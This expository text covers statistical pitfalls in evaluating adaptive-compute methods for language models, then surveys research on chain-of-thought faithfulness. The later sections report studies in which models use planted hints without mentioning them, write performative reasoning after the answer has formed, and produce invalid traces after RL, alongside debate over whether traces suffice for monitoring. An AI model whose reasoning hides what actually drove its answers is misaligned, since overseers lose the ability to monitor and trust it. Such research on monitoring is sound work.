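When a method that works on synthetic tasks shows no gain on natural ones, the method may not help there, it may help too little for the test to detect, or the experiment may have been run in a way that kept any gain from appearing. The interval around the measured difference and the way the experiment was run mostly determine which of these a reader can conclude.

### Four verdicts

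Suppose a controller is worth running only if it adds at least 2 points of accuracy over the fixed-budget baseline. The table shows four results, any of which a paper might report as "no significant improvement".

| Measured difference | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---:|---:|---|
| −1.5 points | −3.2 to +0.2 | No meaningful gain |
| +0.3 points | −0.9 to +1.5 | Equivalence |
| +1.0 points | −2.5 to +4.5 | Inconclusive |
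| 0.0 points | 0.0 to 0.0 | The test could not have shown a gain |

An interval that ends at +0.2 rules out a gain of 2 points, but the method could still be 3 points worse than the baseline. The interval from −0.9 to +1.5 rules out a difference of 2 points in either direction, so for practical purposes the two methods are equally accurate. The interval from −2.5 to +4.5 is consistent with both a useful gain and a harmful loss.

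A difference of exactly zero usually means that the controller never acted. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested several stopping rules on a loop in which one language model writes an answer and another criticises it, for up to six rounds. One rule stops the loop when the critic approves the answer. On the 60 test questions, the loop ran all six rounds under this rule, so the answers were the same as the baseline's. The rule saved nothing on those questions, but the result does not show how good the answers would have been if the loop had stopped early.

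### Six checks, in order

The simplest check is to count how many questions received each amount of compute. With Pagadala's trained classifier for Ouro, the looped model with four loops, 662 of 750 questions from the HellaSwag benchmark stopped after the third loop and the other 88 after the second. The classifier saved 27.9% of the loops, but running exactly three loops on every question would have saved 25%, so the test provides little evidence about adaptation.

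If compute did vary, the experimenter can next check whether it rose with difficulty. On a synthetic task, this means comparing the compute used with the known number of steps. On a natural task, the best substitute for the number of steps is the amount each answer improves with extra compute, measured on separate samples.

The experimenter should then measure the headroom, which is the gap between the oracle and the best fixed budget. If the gap is 3 points and a good controller closes a third of it, the expected gain is 1 point. Few natural benchmarks have enough questions to detect a gain that small.

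A fourth check is to run the same code on the synthetic task where the method originally worked. If the gain doesn't reappear there, the null result on natural questions may come from a bug or a changed setting. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) includes a control with a similar purpose. It compares ways of routing text among the specialised parts of a language model and finds several of them nearly equal in prediction loss. It also tests a different kind of router, whose loss is 0.033 lower than the best of them (90% interval 0.025 to 0.041), so the measurement could detect a difference of that size.

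Scores near the floor or ceiling can also hide a gain. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested many of other researchers' reasoning models. One training method raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 3.3% to 12.0% on MATH-500 but only from 0.0% to 0.3% on the 2024 AIME, which was far too hard for it. A 7-billion-parameter model already scored 94.1% on MATH-500, so further training could add at most 5.9 points.

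The last check is whether a token limit cut runs short. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that answers close to their 32,000-token limit were almost always wrong. A tight limit can hide the benefit of a method that gives hard questions more compute, and it can exaggerate the benefit of one that stops early, as may have happened in DEER's original tests. Experimenters should therefore report the share of cut-off runs for both methods. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which studies when extended reasoning fails, did not record these shares across its data, so readers cannot check this.

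### How many questions a test needs

When two methods answer the same $n$ questions, let $d$ be the share that exactly one of them answers correctly. Each question contributes +1, 0 or −1 to the difference, so the variance per question is about $d$ and the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. A two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power, meaning that it detects a true gain four times out of five, when the gain $\delta$ is about 2.8 standard errors. This gives

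$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,d}{\delta^2}.$$

If the methods disagree on 10% of the questions, detecting a 4-point gain takes $7.84\times0.10/0.04^2=490$ questions.

| Disagreement | 4-point gain | 2-point gain | 1-point gain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 245 | 980 | 3,920 |
| 10% | 490 | 1,960 | 7,840 |
| 20% | 980 | 3,920 | 15,680 |

Detecting half the gain takes four times as many questions. If the methods disagree on 10% of questions, the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond are enough to detect a gain of about 6.3 points. At the same rate, the 30 problems of one AIME are too few to detect any gain, because the methods differ on only three of them. Even if the adaptive method wins all three, the exact two-sided $p$-value is 0.25. It would need at least six wins and no losses to reach significance at the 5% level.

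A small gain is easier to detect when the methods being compared disagree on few questions. The methods in RecurTrace's MathQA test disagreed on only 2.5% of the questions, so the test could detect a gain of about 0.9 points, well below the 2.2 points it found. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes the same point about two methods for answering questions about videos. Adding evidence to the prompt gained 3.0 points and choosing different frames gained 3.5, but the 3.0-point gain was better supported because adding evidence changed fewer results.

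Benchmarks are often too small to support the rankings people draw from them. *PolyRoute* (2026) calculates that its 322 test items can separate its top five systems at a 1% significance level only if they differ by at least 3.6 points, but the largest gap among them is 2.8 points. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that 11 of 40 comparisons on one public leaderboard had too few questions to detect the observed gap with 80% power.

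On that leaderboard, a calculation that treated the two sets of answers as unrelated required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired calculation. It is also easy to underestimate the number needed. Comparing models with accuracies of 65% and 60% whose correct answers overlap moderately takes 1,028 questions, but Kotawala shows that three common formulas or calculators give 515 if the user applies a standard correction for pairing to their output.

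After a null result, it is useful to compare the smallest gain that matters with the smallest gain the test could reliably detect. This is more useful than calculating the test's power to detect the observed difference, as some researchers do, because for a given test that power is just the $p$-value in another form. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) reports a difference of 0.009 on its main measure, but with 172 cases its test could reliably detect only differences of about 0.033 or more. The paper concludes that the test cannot distinguish a small effect from none, and that detecting a difference as small as 0.009 would take 10 to 15 times as many cases.

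### Repeated runs and seeds

A model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so a benchmark score has two sources of noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the randomness in the model's answers prediction noise and the randomness in which questions the benchmark contains data noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates them in the formula for sample size. If the experimenter runs each method $K$ times on every question, then

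$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,\big(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K+\sigma_B^2/K\big)}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the average variances of the two methods' scores over repeated runs on the same question. The term $\omega^2$ measures how much the difference between their true success rates varies from question to question. Repeating the runs reduces only the $\sigma$ terms.

Miller gives an example with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, where $\omega^2=1/9$ and both $\sigma$ terms are $1/6$. The smallest detectable difference is 13.2 points with one run per method and 7.5 with ten. Unlimited runs would only lower it to 6.6 points, so detecting a smaller difference would require more questions. Replaying the same stored chain of thought to both methods also reduces disagreement between them.

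Hochlehnert and colleagues measured prediction noise by testing nine models 20 times each with different random seeds. Accuracy varied by up to 15 points on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME and up to 13 points on 40 problems from another competition. Running the same model on different hardware changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. They recommend running at least ten seeds on test sets this small.

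In retests, many reported gains from reinforcement learning disappeared. The developers of OpenRS had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on three sets of mathematics problems. Over ten seeds on the 2024 AIME, one version scored 28.9%, compared with 28.7% for the model it started from. The spread between seeds implies an interval of roughly −5 to +5 points for the difference on those 30 problems, which rules out a 10-point gain there but leaves a 4-point gain possible. Another model, DeepScaleR, gained about 8 points on both the 2024 and 2025 exams, so the retest could detect an improvement.

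Repeating a run with different seeds measures noise only if the seeds can change the result. *The Deterministic Horizon* labels its three runs with different seeds, but it always chooses the model's most likely next token, so the seeds have no effect on the output. A trained controller should also be retrained with different seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that retraining one model with three different seeds changed its scores more than any change to data or method it tested. Training a controller only once leaves this noise unmeasured, however many test questions the comparison uses.

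### Related questions and multiple comparisons

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent. Questions about the same passage are not independent, because a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. In Miller's data for Anthropic's models, accounting for the shared passages made the standard error on DROP about three times larger, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions. The same problem arises when a generator produces many puzzles from a few templates, or when an experimenter treats ten answers to one question as ten questions. When Kotawala grouped the questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by subject, the number of unresolved gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten rose from four of nine to six.

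Testing many methods at once also produces significant results by chance. Ten methods on eight benchmarks give 80 comparisons, and if no method had any effect, about four would be significant at the 5% level. Statistical corrections reduce these false findings but make real gains harder to detect. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares 37 language models in 666 pairs. With 100 paired observations, correcting for all 666 tests raises the smallest detectable difference from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Restoring the original sensitivity would take about three times as many observations. A null result after such a correction may therefore be weak evidence about any single method.

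Small gains are easier to detect on synthetic tasks, because a generator can produce 8,000 questions as easily as 80. Scores on generated benchmarks can also be very stable. When *DERELAB* (2026), a generated test of reasoning with general rules and exceptions, scored eight models on 20 separate draws of its questions, more than 94% of the variation in accuracy was common to all the draws. A 3-point gain could therefore be clearly significant on a synthetic task and undetectable on a natural one, even if the method worked equally well on both.

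A researcher who claims that a gain has shrunk should test the difference between the two gains. Suppose a method gains 6 points on a synthetic task, give or take 2, and 3 points on a natural one, give or take 4. Only the synthetic gain is significant, but the difference between the gains is 3 points with an interval of about −1.5 to +7.5, so the data are compatible with no shrinkage.

### Testing for equivalence

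An equivalence test measures the evidence against the assumption that two methods differ by at least some margin $m$, whereas an ordinary test measures the evidence against the assumption that they are equal. The usual procedure, TOST (two one-sided tests), checks separately whether the data rule out a difference of $-m$ or lower and a difference of $+m$ or higher. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-m$ and $+m$. A developer who wants to show only that a method that uses less compute isn't much worse needs just one of the two tests, called a non-inferiority test.

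*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) applied this standard to claims that models lose almost nothing when their weights are stored with less precision. None of the 16 claims examined came with a margin set in advance. In the paper's own experiment, the same model compressed in two ways scored 74.28% and 73.70% on 1,000 GSM8K questions, averaged over five versions of each. On 9.1% of the questions, the versions made with one method were wrong and their counterparts were right, and the reverse was true on another 8.5%. A near-zero difference for a controller could likewise result from gains on some questions offsetting losses on others.

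Singh calculates that, with that much disagreement, showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 questions. That is too few for 80% power, because his formula gives each of the two tests an 80% chance of success, but both must succeed to show equivalence. If the true difference is zero, 2,730 questions give about 60% power, and 80% power needs about 3,800.

The equivalence margin matters as much as the sample. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, five of ten pairs of designs count as equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in prediction loss, and all ten do with a margin of 0.03. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 points. Four models' results differ significantly between the two languages, by up to 4.8 points, but still count as equivalent. A margin that wide would be useless for testing adaptive methods, whose gains are often smaller than 5 points.

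Researchers should therefore set the margin before seeing the data and give a practical reason for it. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points because its groups of models differ by 30 to 48 points, and repeats the test at 3 and 7. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) instead reports the smallest margin that each result would pass. It presents these margins as limits on the possible difference rather than as proof of equivalence, and treats a very wide limit as inconclusive.

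### Near-identical scores in an agent loop

Shrivastava's writer and critic answered questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one passage. After each round, a small model turned the new draft into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The main stopping rule ended the loop when the distance between the new list and the previous one stayed below 0.06 for two rounds in a row.

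One question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera. The first four drafts grew from 16 words to 162, while the distance between successive drafts fell from 0.144 to 0.027 to 0.007, so the rule stopped the loop at round four. Each draft's quality score combined four measures, including relevance and faithfulness to the passages, that a language model scored from 0 to 1. The draft at which the loop stopped scored 0.62, and a later one scored 0.66.

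The study set a non-inferiority margin of 0.02 on this score. The table compares each policy with running all six rounds on the 60 test questions.

| Policy | Average rounds | Change in tokens | Change in quality | Non-inferior? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Stop when drafts settle | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 | Not shown |
| Always three rounds | 3.00 | −53% | +0.001 | Not shown |
| First draft only | 1.00 | −86% | +0.030 | Yes |

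The stopping rule's difference of −0.004 has a $p$-value of 0.81, which implies a standard error of about 0.017. The data therefore cannot rule out a loss of 0.03, which is larger than the margin. Certifying the rule with 80% power would take roughly 250 questions if its true effect were zero, and 400 if it were −0.004. Shrivastava acknowledges that the test did not certify the rule but still describes stopping early as safe, which the result does not establish.

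The first draft passed because its measured quality was higher, so even a wide interval stayed above the margin. Its gain over six rounds was not significant ($p=0.17$). Always stopping after three rounds used fewer tokens than the adaptive rule at about the same measured quality, and taking the first draft used far fewer still. The study therefore gives no reason to prefer the adaptive rule, even if the rule passed a larger test.

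An oracle that picked the best-scoring round for each question gained 0.115, which Shrivastava interprets as a large opportunity for better stopping. Some of this gain is probably luck, as with other hindsight oracles. If all six drafts were equally good and each score had a random error of 0.09, picking the highest score would appear to gain about 0.114.

### A preregistered test on Ouro

Pagadala fixed his verdicts for the comparison between the trained classifier and Ouro's built-in gate before opening the test data. The sealed test set had 8,517 questions, of which 4,750 came from three main benchmarks and the rest from two unfamiliar ones. Savings are percentage points of the four-loop budget, averaged over the main benchmarks. The protocol applied the first matching row of this table:

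| Result for the classifier | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Loses more than 1 point of accuracy on any main benchmark | Fail: over the accuracy budget |
| Saves at least 2 points more than the gate, with the 95% interval above zero | Pass |
| The interval's upper end is below 2 points | Fail: no meaningful advantage |
| Anything else | Inconclusive |

The classifier passed, because the interval around its 5.3-point lead ran from 4.9 to 5.7. A pass requires only that the measured accuracy loss stays within 1 point. The protocol stated in advance that on two of the benchmarks the test could not show statistically that the loss was within this limit. Even if a method lost no accuracy overall, a few answers would change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If 5–10% of answers changed, the expected upper bound on the loss would be above the 1-point limit, at 1.16 to 1.65 points for the 1,000 CommonsenseQA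 questions and 1.34 to 1.90 for the 750 from HellaSwag.

### How the selection rule reversed the result

Pagadala compared two rules for choosing one operating point per method and benchmark. The simple rule chose the operating point with the largest saving among those with a measured accuracy loss of at most 1 point. The stricter rule also required the upper bound on that loss to be at most 1 point. The table shows test results under both rules, with accuracy losses in brackets.

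| Selection rule | Method | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | HellaSwag | Average saving |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple | Classifier | 30.5% (1.13) | 35.7% (1.10) | 35.1% (1.07) | 33.7% |
| Simple | Built-in gate | 40.3% (1.57) | 35.9% (1.20) | 31.6% (0.67) | 35.9% |
| Stricter | Classifier | 15.7% (0.17) | 28.2% (0.60) | 27.9% (0.40) | 23.9% |
| Stricter | Built-in gate | 13.6% (0.20) | 16.1% (−0.10) | 26.2% (0.13) | 18.6% |

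Under the simple rule, the classifier saved 2.2 points less than the gate (interval −2.6 to −1.8). Both intervals are narrow and exclude zero, so a paper that used only one rule could have reported either method as the clear winner, depending on the rule.

The comparison isn't quite fair under either rule. With the simple rule, five of the six accuracy losses exceeded the 1-point budget on the test set, and the gate's lead came entirely from OpenBookQA, where its accuracy fell by 1.57 points. With the stricter rule, the classifier lost an average of 0.39 points of accuracy and the gate only 0.08, so the classifier's larger saving came partly from using more of the budget. The choice of the stricter rule wasn't neutral either, because Pagadala made it after an exploratory analysis of development data showed the classifier ahead under that rule. The classifier did keep its lead on new questions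 in the sealed test.

The upper bound depends on how many answers change as well as on the net loss, which is one possible reason for the reversal. In a later analysis of the development data, Pagadala set both methods to save 20% of the loops. The classifier changed whether the answer was correct on 1.3 of every 100 questions, and the gate did so on 3.3, with no clear difference in net accuracy. Fewer changes give a narrower interval, which would let the classifier stop earlier under the stricter rule. However, the untrained rule, which stops when the answer probabilities settle, changed even more answers than the gate and still saved about as much as the classifier on the test set.

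### No demonstrated advantage and an unfamiliar benchmark

The classifier led this untrained rule by 0.1 points, and the interval around that lead ended at +0.7. Neither a verdict of no meaningful advantage nor one of equivalence applies, because the protocol's verdicts covered only the comparison with the gate. Pagadala also set no equivalence margin for this comparison and singled out the untrained rule after seeing the test results. If the protocol's 2-point standard did apply, the interval would rule out a meaningful advantage, and it would also fit inside an equivalence margin of 2 points.

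The interval also treats the trained classifier and all the thresholds as fixed. An earlier estimate on the development data, made by retraining the classifier and choosing the thresholds again for each part of the data, put the classifier 5.1 points ahead of the untrained rule. Repeating the whole procedure could therefore change the result by more than the interval suggests.

For the two unfamiliar benchmarks, each method used one threshold for all tasks. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge, the classifier saved 30.8% of the loops and lost 0.71 points of accuracy. On Social IQa, which asks about social situations, it saved 48.1%, but accuracy fell from 43.32% to 40.05% (3.26 points before rounding). It stopped after the second loop on 1,785 of the 1,930 questions, so it behaved almost like a fixed setting of two loops. The built-in gate lost no accuracy on Social IQa but saved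 only 2.8% of the loops.

The study covers only one model. Every question is multiple choice, with a single stopping decision, so the results may not apply to models that write out long chains of reasoning. Pagadala calculated the savings from stored runs rather than measuring running time. No preregistered test compared the methods at equal accuracy loss, and he cannot run a new confirmatory test on the same 8,517 questions because he has seen the results.

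## Judging the answer and the reasoning separately

Most of the tests described so far score only the final answer. Someone who reads the reasoning to check a calculation or find out why a model chose an option also needs to know whether the reasoning is sound and whether the answer came from it. Adaptive methods affect both because they change how much reasoning there is to read.

### Four properties

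For the earlier question of how many divisors 360 has, the model's answer is correct if it is 24. The trace, the text the model writes before its answer, is valid if its steps are true and follow from one another. One valid trace factors 360 into $2^3\cdot3^2\cdot5$ and multiplies $(3+1)(2+1)(1+1)$ to get 24.

The trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. It would be unfaithful if the model had memorised 24 in training and didn't use the multiplication to get it. The retained text, which is what remains after a controller stops the model, is sufficient if it justifies the answer without further work. The factorisation and the multiplication together are sufficient, but the factorisation alone is not.

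These properties can come apart:

| What the model does | Correct answer | Valid trace | Faithful trace | Sufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out 24 by the steps it writes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remembers 24, then writes the same steps | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Swaps two exponents, writes $2^2\cdot3^3\cdot5$, and still gets 24 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Multiplies $4\times3\times2$ wrongly and answers 26 | No | No | Yes | No |
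| Answers 24 after a controller stops it at the factorisation | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |

Researchers can check whether the answer is correct against an answer key, and a careful reader or a program can judge the reasoning's validity and sufficiency from the text. Faithfulness depends on what happened inside the network, so researchers test it indirectly, usually by changing the reasoning trace or the question and observing the effect on the answer.

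### Cutting and altering the trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced several such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30% of an invented population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population have at least four.

The first test cuts the trace short:

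1. The model writes its full reasoning and answers.
2. The experimenters cut the reasoning after each sentence in turn, starting with no text at all.
3. The model answers again from each shortened version.
4. The experimenters count how often these answers differ from the original one.

If the model gives the same answer after the first sentence as after the last, the later sentences probably did not determine it.

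The second test inserts an error and lets the model continue from there. In the television question, another model changed 24% to 20%. The tested model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% as the closest. If it had ignored its own text, it would have answered 7.2%.

The table shows accuracy on five of the eight sets, and roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where the experimenters cut the trace or inserted an error.

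| Question set | Accuracy without reasoning | With reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by an error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 88% | 90% | 5% | 11% |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

On ARC-Easy, the model's answers hardly depended on the reasoning trace, but it could answer 96% of the questions without one. This result may show only that the questions were easy. A person who knows the capital of Peru would give the same answer even if someone interrupted their explanation.

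Sensitivity can mislead too. On LogiQA, reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point. A model unsure between two options may switch after almost any change to its prompt, whether or not it uses the steps in the text.

The error test is also hard to interpret because a model that reads its trace closely may correct the mistake, and its answer then stays the same, as it would if the model had ignored the trace. Lanham and colleagues estimate that at least 80% of the inserted sentences were plausible errors, so some may have contained no real mistake.

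A third test replaces the whole trace with filler made of rows of dots. If the model needed only extra computation before answering, the dots might help as much as the words. The dots did not raise accuracy on any set. But the model had not been trained to use them, so the test does not rule out that a model with such training could compute while producing filler. Rewording the trace made little difference to accuracy on most sets, which suggests that the trace's benefit did not come from information hidden in the choice of words.

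Lanham and colleagues had no independent record of the model's internal reasoning. Each test can therefore provide evidence against one kind of unfaithfulness, but passing all of them would not prove that a trace is faithful. They also point out that a model might reach an answer before explaining it and still explain it accurately.

### Faithfulness or ability

Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes using a simpler measure, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, the 175-billion-parameter model gave the same answer both ways more often than a 13-billion-parameter one. They took this as a sign that the larger model's reasoning was less faithful.

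They also generated sums of 2 to 16 numbers and tested the models on them. Larger models kept their answers more often, and all models did so more often on easier sums. One would expect both results if capable models do not need to write out easy sums.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of open models. They noticed that a weak model may choose the same letter every time, whatever the question, and so give the same answer with and without reasoning. They corrected for this by asking the question again without reasoning and with the options in a new order:

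$$U_{\text{norm}}=\frac{\text{share of answers that stay the same with reasoning}}{\text{share of letters that stay the same after reordering}}.$$

After the correction, the weak models no longer appeared unfaithful. The measure also rose with accuracy, which explained 74% of its variation, compared with 2.5% before the correction. Bentham and colleagues therefore doubt that the corrected measure reflects faithfulness.

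Part of that correlation comes from the correction, which divides by how often a model chooses the same letter after the options are reordered. That rate is 1 for a model that always chooses A and about 0.25 for a model that follows the content of four options. If both models keep 90% of their answers, the first scores 0.9 and the second 3.6, even though their reasoning had the same effect. This weakens the correlation as evidence, but the original measure still cannot distinguish unfaithful reasoning from an easy question or a habit of choosing one letter.

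An experimenter can reduce the problem by having the model answer each question several times without reasoning, then sorting the questions by how often it answers correctly. Finding that the answer stays the same when the trace is changed is more informative on questions the model rarely gets right without a trace.

### Planted hints

Another test checks whether the trace mentions a hint that changed the model's answer. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option A. The experimenter keeps the cases where the model switches to A and counts how many of those traces mention the remark.

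*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models often used such hints without acknowledging them. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Reasoning Theater* that reinforcement learning made the traces more faithful at first, but not fully so. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also reports unfaithful reasoning in more natural settings, without planted hints.

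Some switches happen by chance. Suppose the model switches to option A on 30 of 100 questions after the hint, and on 5 of 100 when the experimenter repeats the question without the hint. The hint then probably caused about 25 of the 30 switches. In the other five, a trace that leaves out the hint is accurate, so even faithful traces would mention the hint in only about 83% of the switches.

Mentioning the hint does not prove that it affected the answer, and a trace that omits it is not necessarily false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the usual scoring assumes a network's computation can be written as a neat sequence of steps. A trace might accurately describe a real calculation but leave out that the professor's remark decided between two close options. That trace is incomplete, which matters to someone looking for bias, but the calculation may still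 have contributed to the answer.

An earlier version of the test, by Turpin and colleagues in 2023, supports a similarly limited conclusion. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes it as a comparison of similar cases that differ in a biasing feature. The feature changes the answer, but none of the traces mention it. This shows that the question can affect the answer without acting through the reasoning text, though the text may still have an effect of its own.

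How often models acknowledge a hint also varies with the model and the hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned planted hints more often than ordinary models did, with large differences between types of hint. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Opus 4 used hints in the prompt much less often than earlier Claude models did, which left fewer cases in which to test whether it acknowledged them.

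A method that favours short traces may also favour those that omit a real influence on the answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* also compared traces that mentioned the cue with traces from the same model that did not. The trace that left it out was shorter in 69% of comparisons for a Gemini model, 73% for DeepSeek's and 82% for Qwen's. Part of this difference is automatic, because mentioning a cue takes a few words.

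METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replied to this line of work in August 2025 with *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. METR accepts that nobody should take everything in a trace at face value, but argues that a trace can be useful without recording every step. It compares the trace to a scratchpad, which a model uses for work that takes memory or planning. Its experiments suggest that a trace might contain enough information for developers to monitor the model.

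The two positions are compatible. A model can follow a hint, such as a professor's suggestion, without writing anything down, but it may be unable to do a long calculation without writing out the steps. A model's failure to mention a hint is therefore weak evidence about whether it used the written steps of a difficult proof.

### Answers that form before the text

Models can do some reasoning without writing any steps. In *Beyond Chains of Thought*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2025) tested 18 models that have no separate reasoning phase. They told the models to reply in a language other than English if, for example, 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if it is less. The language of the reply shows the result of the model's comparison before it has written any working. GPT-4.5 chose the right language on about 75% of 4,000 items.

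English was never the right language in those items, so a model could have scored well by always switching languages. Hagendorff and Fabi therefore ran 800 items where English was right, and the models averaged 86.5%. They still cannot rule out that some models relied on other shortcuts.

Boppana and colleagues looked for answers that form early in a reasoning trace. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU. At points throughout each trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the model's hidden states up to that point, forced the model to answer immediately, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor that read only the text and reported which option, if any, the model had settled on.

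On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were often correct near the start, long before the monitor could identify an answer. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe's confidence was above 90% before the reasoning began. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

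The mismatch measure is based on how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose during the trace, and it is zero when both rose at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the two benchmarks differed much less.

The measure partly reflects how easy the questions are. If the probe is already 90% accurate at the start, it has little room to improve, whereas the monitor can't identify the model's choice until the model writes something that reveals it. A value near zero can also occur when there is a steady gap, because two methods can improve at the same rate while one stays more accurate. On GPQA Diamond, the probe and the forced answers were still somewhat more accurate than the monitor.

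Both early readings also have confounds. A probe can find information that the network does not use, so a probe that predicts the answer does not prove that the model's answer is already fixed. And a model forced to answer early may compute an answer when prompted, rather than output one it had already computed.

An early answer can also change. In a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an option that would be correct in Python 2. At step 38, the trace began to discuss the differences in Python 3, and both the written answer and the probe's prediction changed. A controller that stopped the reasoning at 90% confidence would have kept the wrong answer.

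Boppana and colleagues checked whether expressions of doubt or sudden insight were also performative. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe stayed at 90% confidence or higher throughout. Changes of direction, such as reconsidering or backtracking, occurred 0.020 times per step in those traces and 0.045 times per step in the others. By this count they were only a little more than twice as common in the less confident traces, although the paper's abstract describes them as occurring "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe's prediction. They did not reliably come just before or after a shift, and the results depended on how many steps apart the researchers still counted as close.

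The probe could also be used to decide when to stop reasoning. Stopping at 95% confidence on MMLU-Redux kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy and saved 68% of its tokens. Stopping at 80% confidence on GPQA Diamond kept the same share of accuracy and saved half of the tokens. In the abstract, the savings are up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA Diamond. The answer in this test came directly from the probe, so a user could receive a correct answer with a trace that stops before reaching it. The reader may need the missing text to check the work, even if that text had no effect on the answer.

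### Mazes with checkable traces

A program can't easily check natural-language reasoning, but it can check a maze search that follows exact rules. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers from scratch to find paths through 30 × 30 mazes. Each model had to write out a run of A*, a standard search algorithm, before giving the path.

For each cell $n$, A* adds the distance travelled from the start, $g(n)$, to an estimate of the distance left, $h(n)$. It then explores the cell with the smallest total. The training text recorded every cell the algorithm added to its list or finished exploring. A checker replayed each trace the model wrote. It rejected a trace that entered a wall, explored a cell not on the list, failed to reach the goal, or led to a different path from the one the model gave as its answer.

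A model trained on 500,000 mazes without loops, paired with correct traces, found a valid path in 79.9% of new mazes of the same kind, and 97.7% of those paths came with a valid trace. Another model, trained on more irregular mazes, found a path in 56.2% of new ones, and only 81.1% of those paths came with a valid trace.

The link weakened further on searches longer than those in training. The table comes from a model trained on 50,000 mazes.

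| Length of the A* trace (tokens) | Correct paths | Valid traces among them |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1,000–3,500, as in training | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

A single mistake makes a whole trace invalid, so longer traces should fail more often even if the model makes errors at the same rate at every step. The searches in the last row are almost twice as long as the average search in the first. At a constant error rate, about three quarters of their traces would still be valid, so length alone probably does not explain the fall to 51.8%.

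Valmeekam and colleagues then gave each training maze a trace from a different maze. Models trained this way wrote traces with no valid connection to the maze they were solving, yet found 83.3% of the paths in mazes without loops and 89.1% in the irregular ones. A model trained without any traces found only 10.0% of the paths in mazes without loops. Writing a trace therefore greatly improved accuracy, even when the trace did not match the maze. Accuracy fell when only some of the training traces came from other mazes, and recovered as that share grew. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the consistency of the traces mattered more than their meaning.

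Rewarding correct paths did not reliably improve the traces. Further training with reinforcement learning raised the second model's accuracy on irregular mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the model trained on mazes without loops, accuracy rose by about 10 points and trace validity stayed near 98%. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper on the maze experiments, calls this unsurprising because such training usually rewards only the final answer.

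Trace length was also an unreliable sign of how much work a maze required. For the model trained on mazes without loops, the rank correlation between trace length and the length of the A* search was 0.98 on mazes without loops but 0.02 on irregular ones. Testing the model only on familiar mazes would have made it look highly adaptive.

These were small models trained on one narrow task, though fine-tuning a pretrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gave largely similar results. The content of reasoning may still matter elsewhere. In the algebra questions that Lanham and colleagues used, changing the reasoning text changed many answers.

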